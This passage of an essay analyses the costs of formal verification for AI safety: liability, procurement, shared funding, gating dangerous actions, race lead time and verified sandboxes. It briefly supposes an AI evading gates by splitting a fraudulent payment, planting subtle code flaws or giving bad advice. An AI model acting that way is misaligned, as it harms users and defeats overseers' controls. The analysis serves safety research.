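Proven code can still have bugs too. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a library that reads data in pieces, whose fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it. A proof that this test never crashes would be valid, but a program that used the library to read 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source would read 16 bytes past the end. Lim and colleagues have written specifications for 29 libraries that allow any legal sequence of calls. Proving that the libraries meet these specifications will be harder, because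 the prover has to consider arbitrarily long sequences and all the state the library keeps between calls. The token prices for the 123 libraries therefore don't apply to this stronger guarantee.

### Liability, procurement and shared funding

Legal liability could make developers bear more of the losses, but its effect would depend heavily on the details of the law. If a certificate protected a company from lawsuits, the company would have a reason to prove something weak, such as that its program doesn't crash on one particular test. It would be safer to make developers pay for harm regardless of what they had proved. A good proof would then save them money by preventing harm. This works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

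A large buyer can remove verified AI's competitive disadvantage by requiring a proof from every bidder. Each bidder then pays the tax and can include it in the price. If the buyer also publishes the specification, the bidders don't each have to write one, and their proofs are easier to compare. But the buyer may get fewer bids, and still needs an expert to check that the specification is worth meeting.

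Shared funding suits common components because, as *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out, their maintainers bear most of the cost of a proof that benefits everyone. If verifying OpenSSL costs the reported forecast of $220,000, 100 companies could each pay $2,200. A foundation can also fund a proof. According to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, the Beneficial AI Foundation is paying for a Lean proof of Signal's messaging software through a programme called Signal Shot.

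Verifying a program doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for secure web connections, but few people adopted it. Developers would have had to rewrite applications that used OpenSSL, because miTLS offers different functions. Proofs about existing compiled code avoid this problem.

Public funders and consortia are unlikely to pay for proofs about one company's own product, especially if it changes every week. For AI developers, that product includes the rules about what their agents may do, so they would need liability, procurement or customers who value the guarantee to justify paying for those proofs themselves.

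### Saving the expense for dangerous actions

A developer can also reduce the tax by applying expensive safety measures only to the few actions that could cause a catastrophe. If every action costs the same, the overhead for the whole system is

overhead = share of actions × (cost multiplier − 1)

| Share of actions treated | 10 times the cost | 100 times | 10,000 times, as with randomized smoothing |
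|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 1% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 1,000% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% | 10,000% |

If safety measures make one action in a thousand cost a hundred times as much, total spending rises by only about 10%. But dangerous actions may be larger than average. If they use 20 times as much computing as other actions before any safety measures, one action in a thousand accounts for about 2% of spending, and the same hundredfold increase adds 194% to the total.

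The developer also has to recognise dangerous actions in advance. Suppose an AI takes a million actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A detector catches 95% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It sends 10,940 actions for the expensive treatment, including 9,990 harmless ones. The overhead is 108%, compared with 10% for a perfect detector, and 50 dangerous actions still get through.

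It is often better to design the system so that nobody has to guess. Companies let only a few people use the bank account and make everyone else ask, so they don't have to predict which employees might steal. The verified payment program around the invoice assistant works similarly, because it controls the only way to send money. Similar controls could apply to deleting a database, releasing software and changing an agent's permissions.

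A strong argument for the verified software layer is that many expensive mistakes are made through a small number of commands, and a proof about those commands covers every action that uses them.

A gate works less well where harm doesn't require a special command. An assistant could give a manager bad advice, put a subtle flaw in a program or split one fraudulent payment into two permitted ones. Each step looks ordinary, so no gate would stop it. A developer could send all advice for expensive checks, but then the treated share would be close to 100% and the saving would disappear.

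### Lead time

Even if verification adds little expense, the delay can erase a developer's lead. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest competitor and starts verification only after finishing its product. A project as long as the four-week Signal proof would leave it about two months ahead. One as long as the 102-day xv6 project would put it 11 days behind. In practice, some of the proof work could overlap with development, which would shorten the delay.

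After that, checking the proof takes very little time, but people take longer to discuss the specification. If that discussion delayed every weekly release by two days, the delays would add up to 104 days a year, more than the entire lead. A race is therefore another reason to verify only the parts with stable rules.

AI may reduce the delay from verification more than the cost, since agents can work in parallel. The Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours of checking work, which may have cost over $1 million. A rich company might pay that to save a month, but a smaller competitor couldn't, so fast verification could favour the largest developers even if proofs are cheap on average.

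In Dalrymple's 2024 model of a race, the choice of design also depends on trust. Its expected results for two developers favor safe designs over mainstream AI only if a developer thinks its competitor is at least 57% likely to choose safe designs too. An agreement that both sides could check would help, and a formal proof is unusually easy to check. But each developer would also need to confirm that its competitor was actually running the verified system, which a proof file can't show.

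The model's inputs don't describe the software proofs that people have completed so far. A verified container would probably reduce performance far less than the model's safe designs do, so its developer should have better odds than in the model. But the model assumes that safe designs prevent nearly all catastrophic accidents. Nobody has shown that a container could prevent nearly all of them when the AI inside can still give advice, write software and spend money within its permissions.

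### An unsafe AI in a verified sandbox

The xv6 theorem illustrates the limits of a container. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that a user can run an unverified program in a sandbox without letting it corrupt the kernel. The program can modify only the files it has been given access to, and the system works normally again after a restart. Until that restart, however, the theorem doesn't limit what the program can print on the screen.

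If the program were an AI assistant, the files would be safe, but the assistant could still tell the user to pay a fraudulent bill. A verified sandbox protects against an AI that tries to break out or damage the computer. It doesn't make the AI honest, give it good judgement or stop people from acting on its advice.

A developer could therefore offer a well-verified product at a competitive price without making the AI inside it any safer. The product would still be worth buying because it would prevent many break-ins and some expensive accidents. But its low tax would be weak evidence about the price of an AI that people could trust outside the sandbox.
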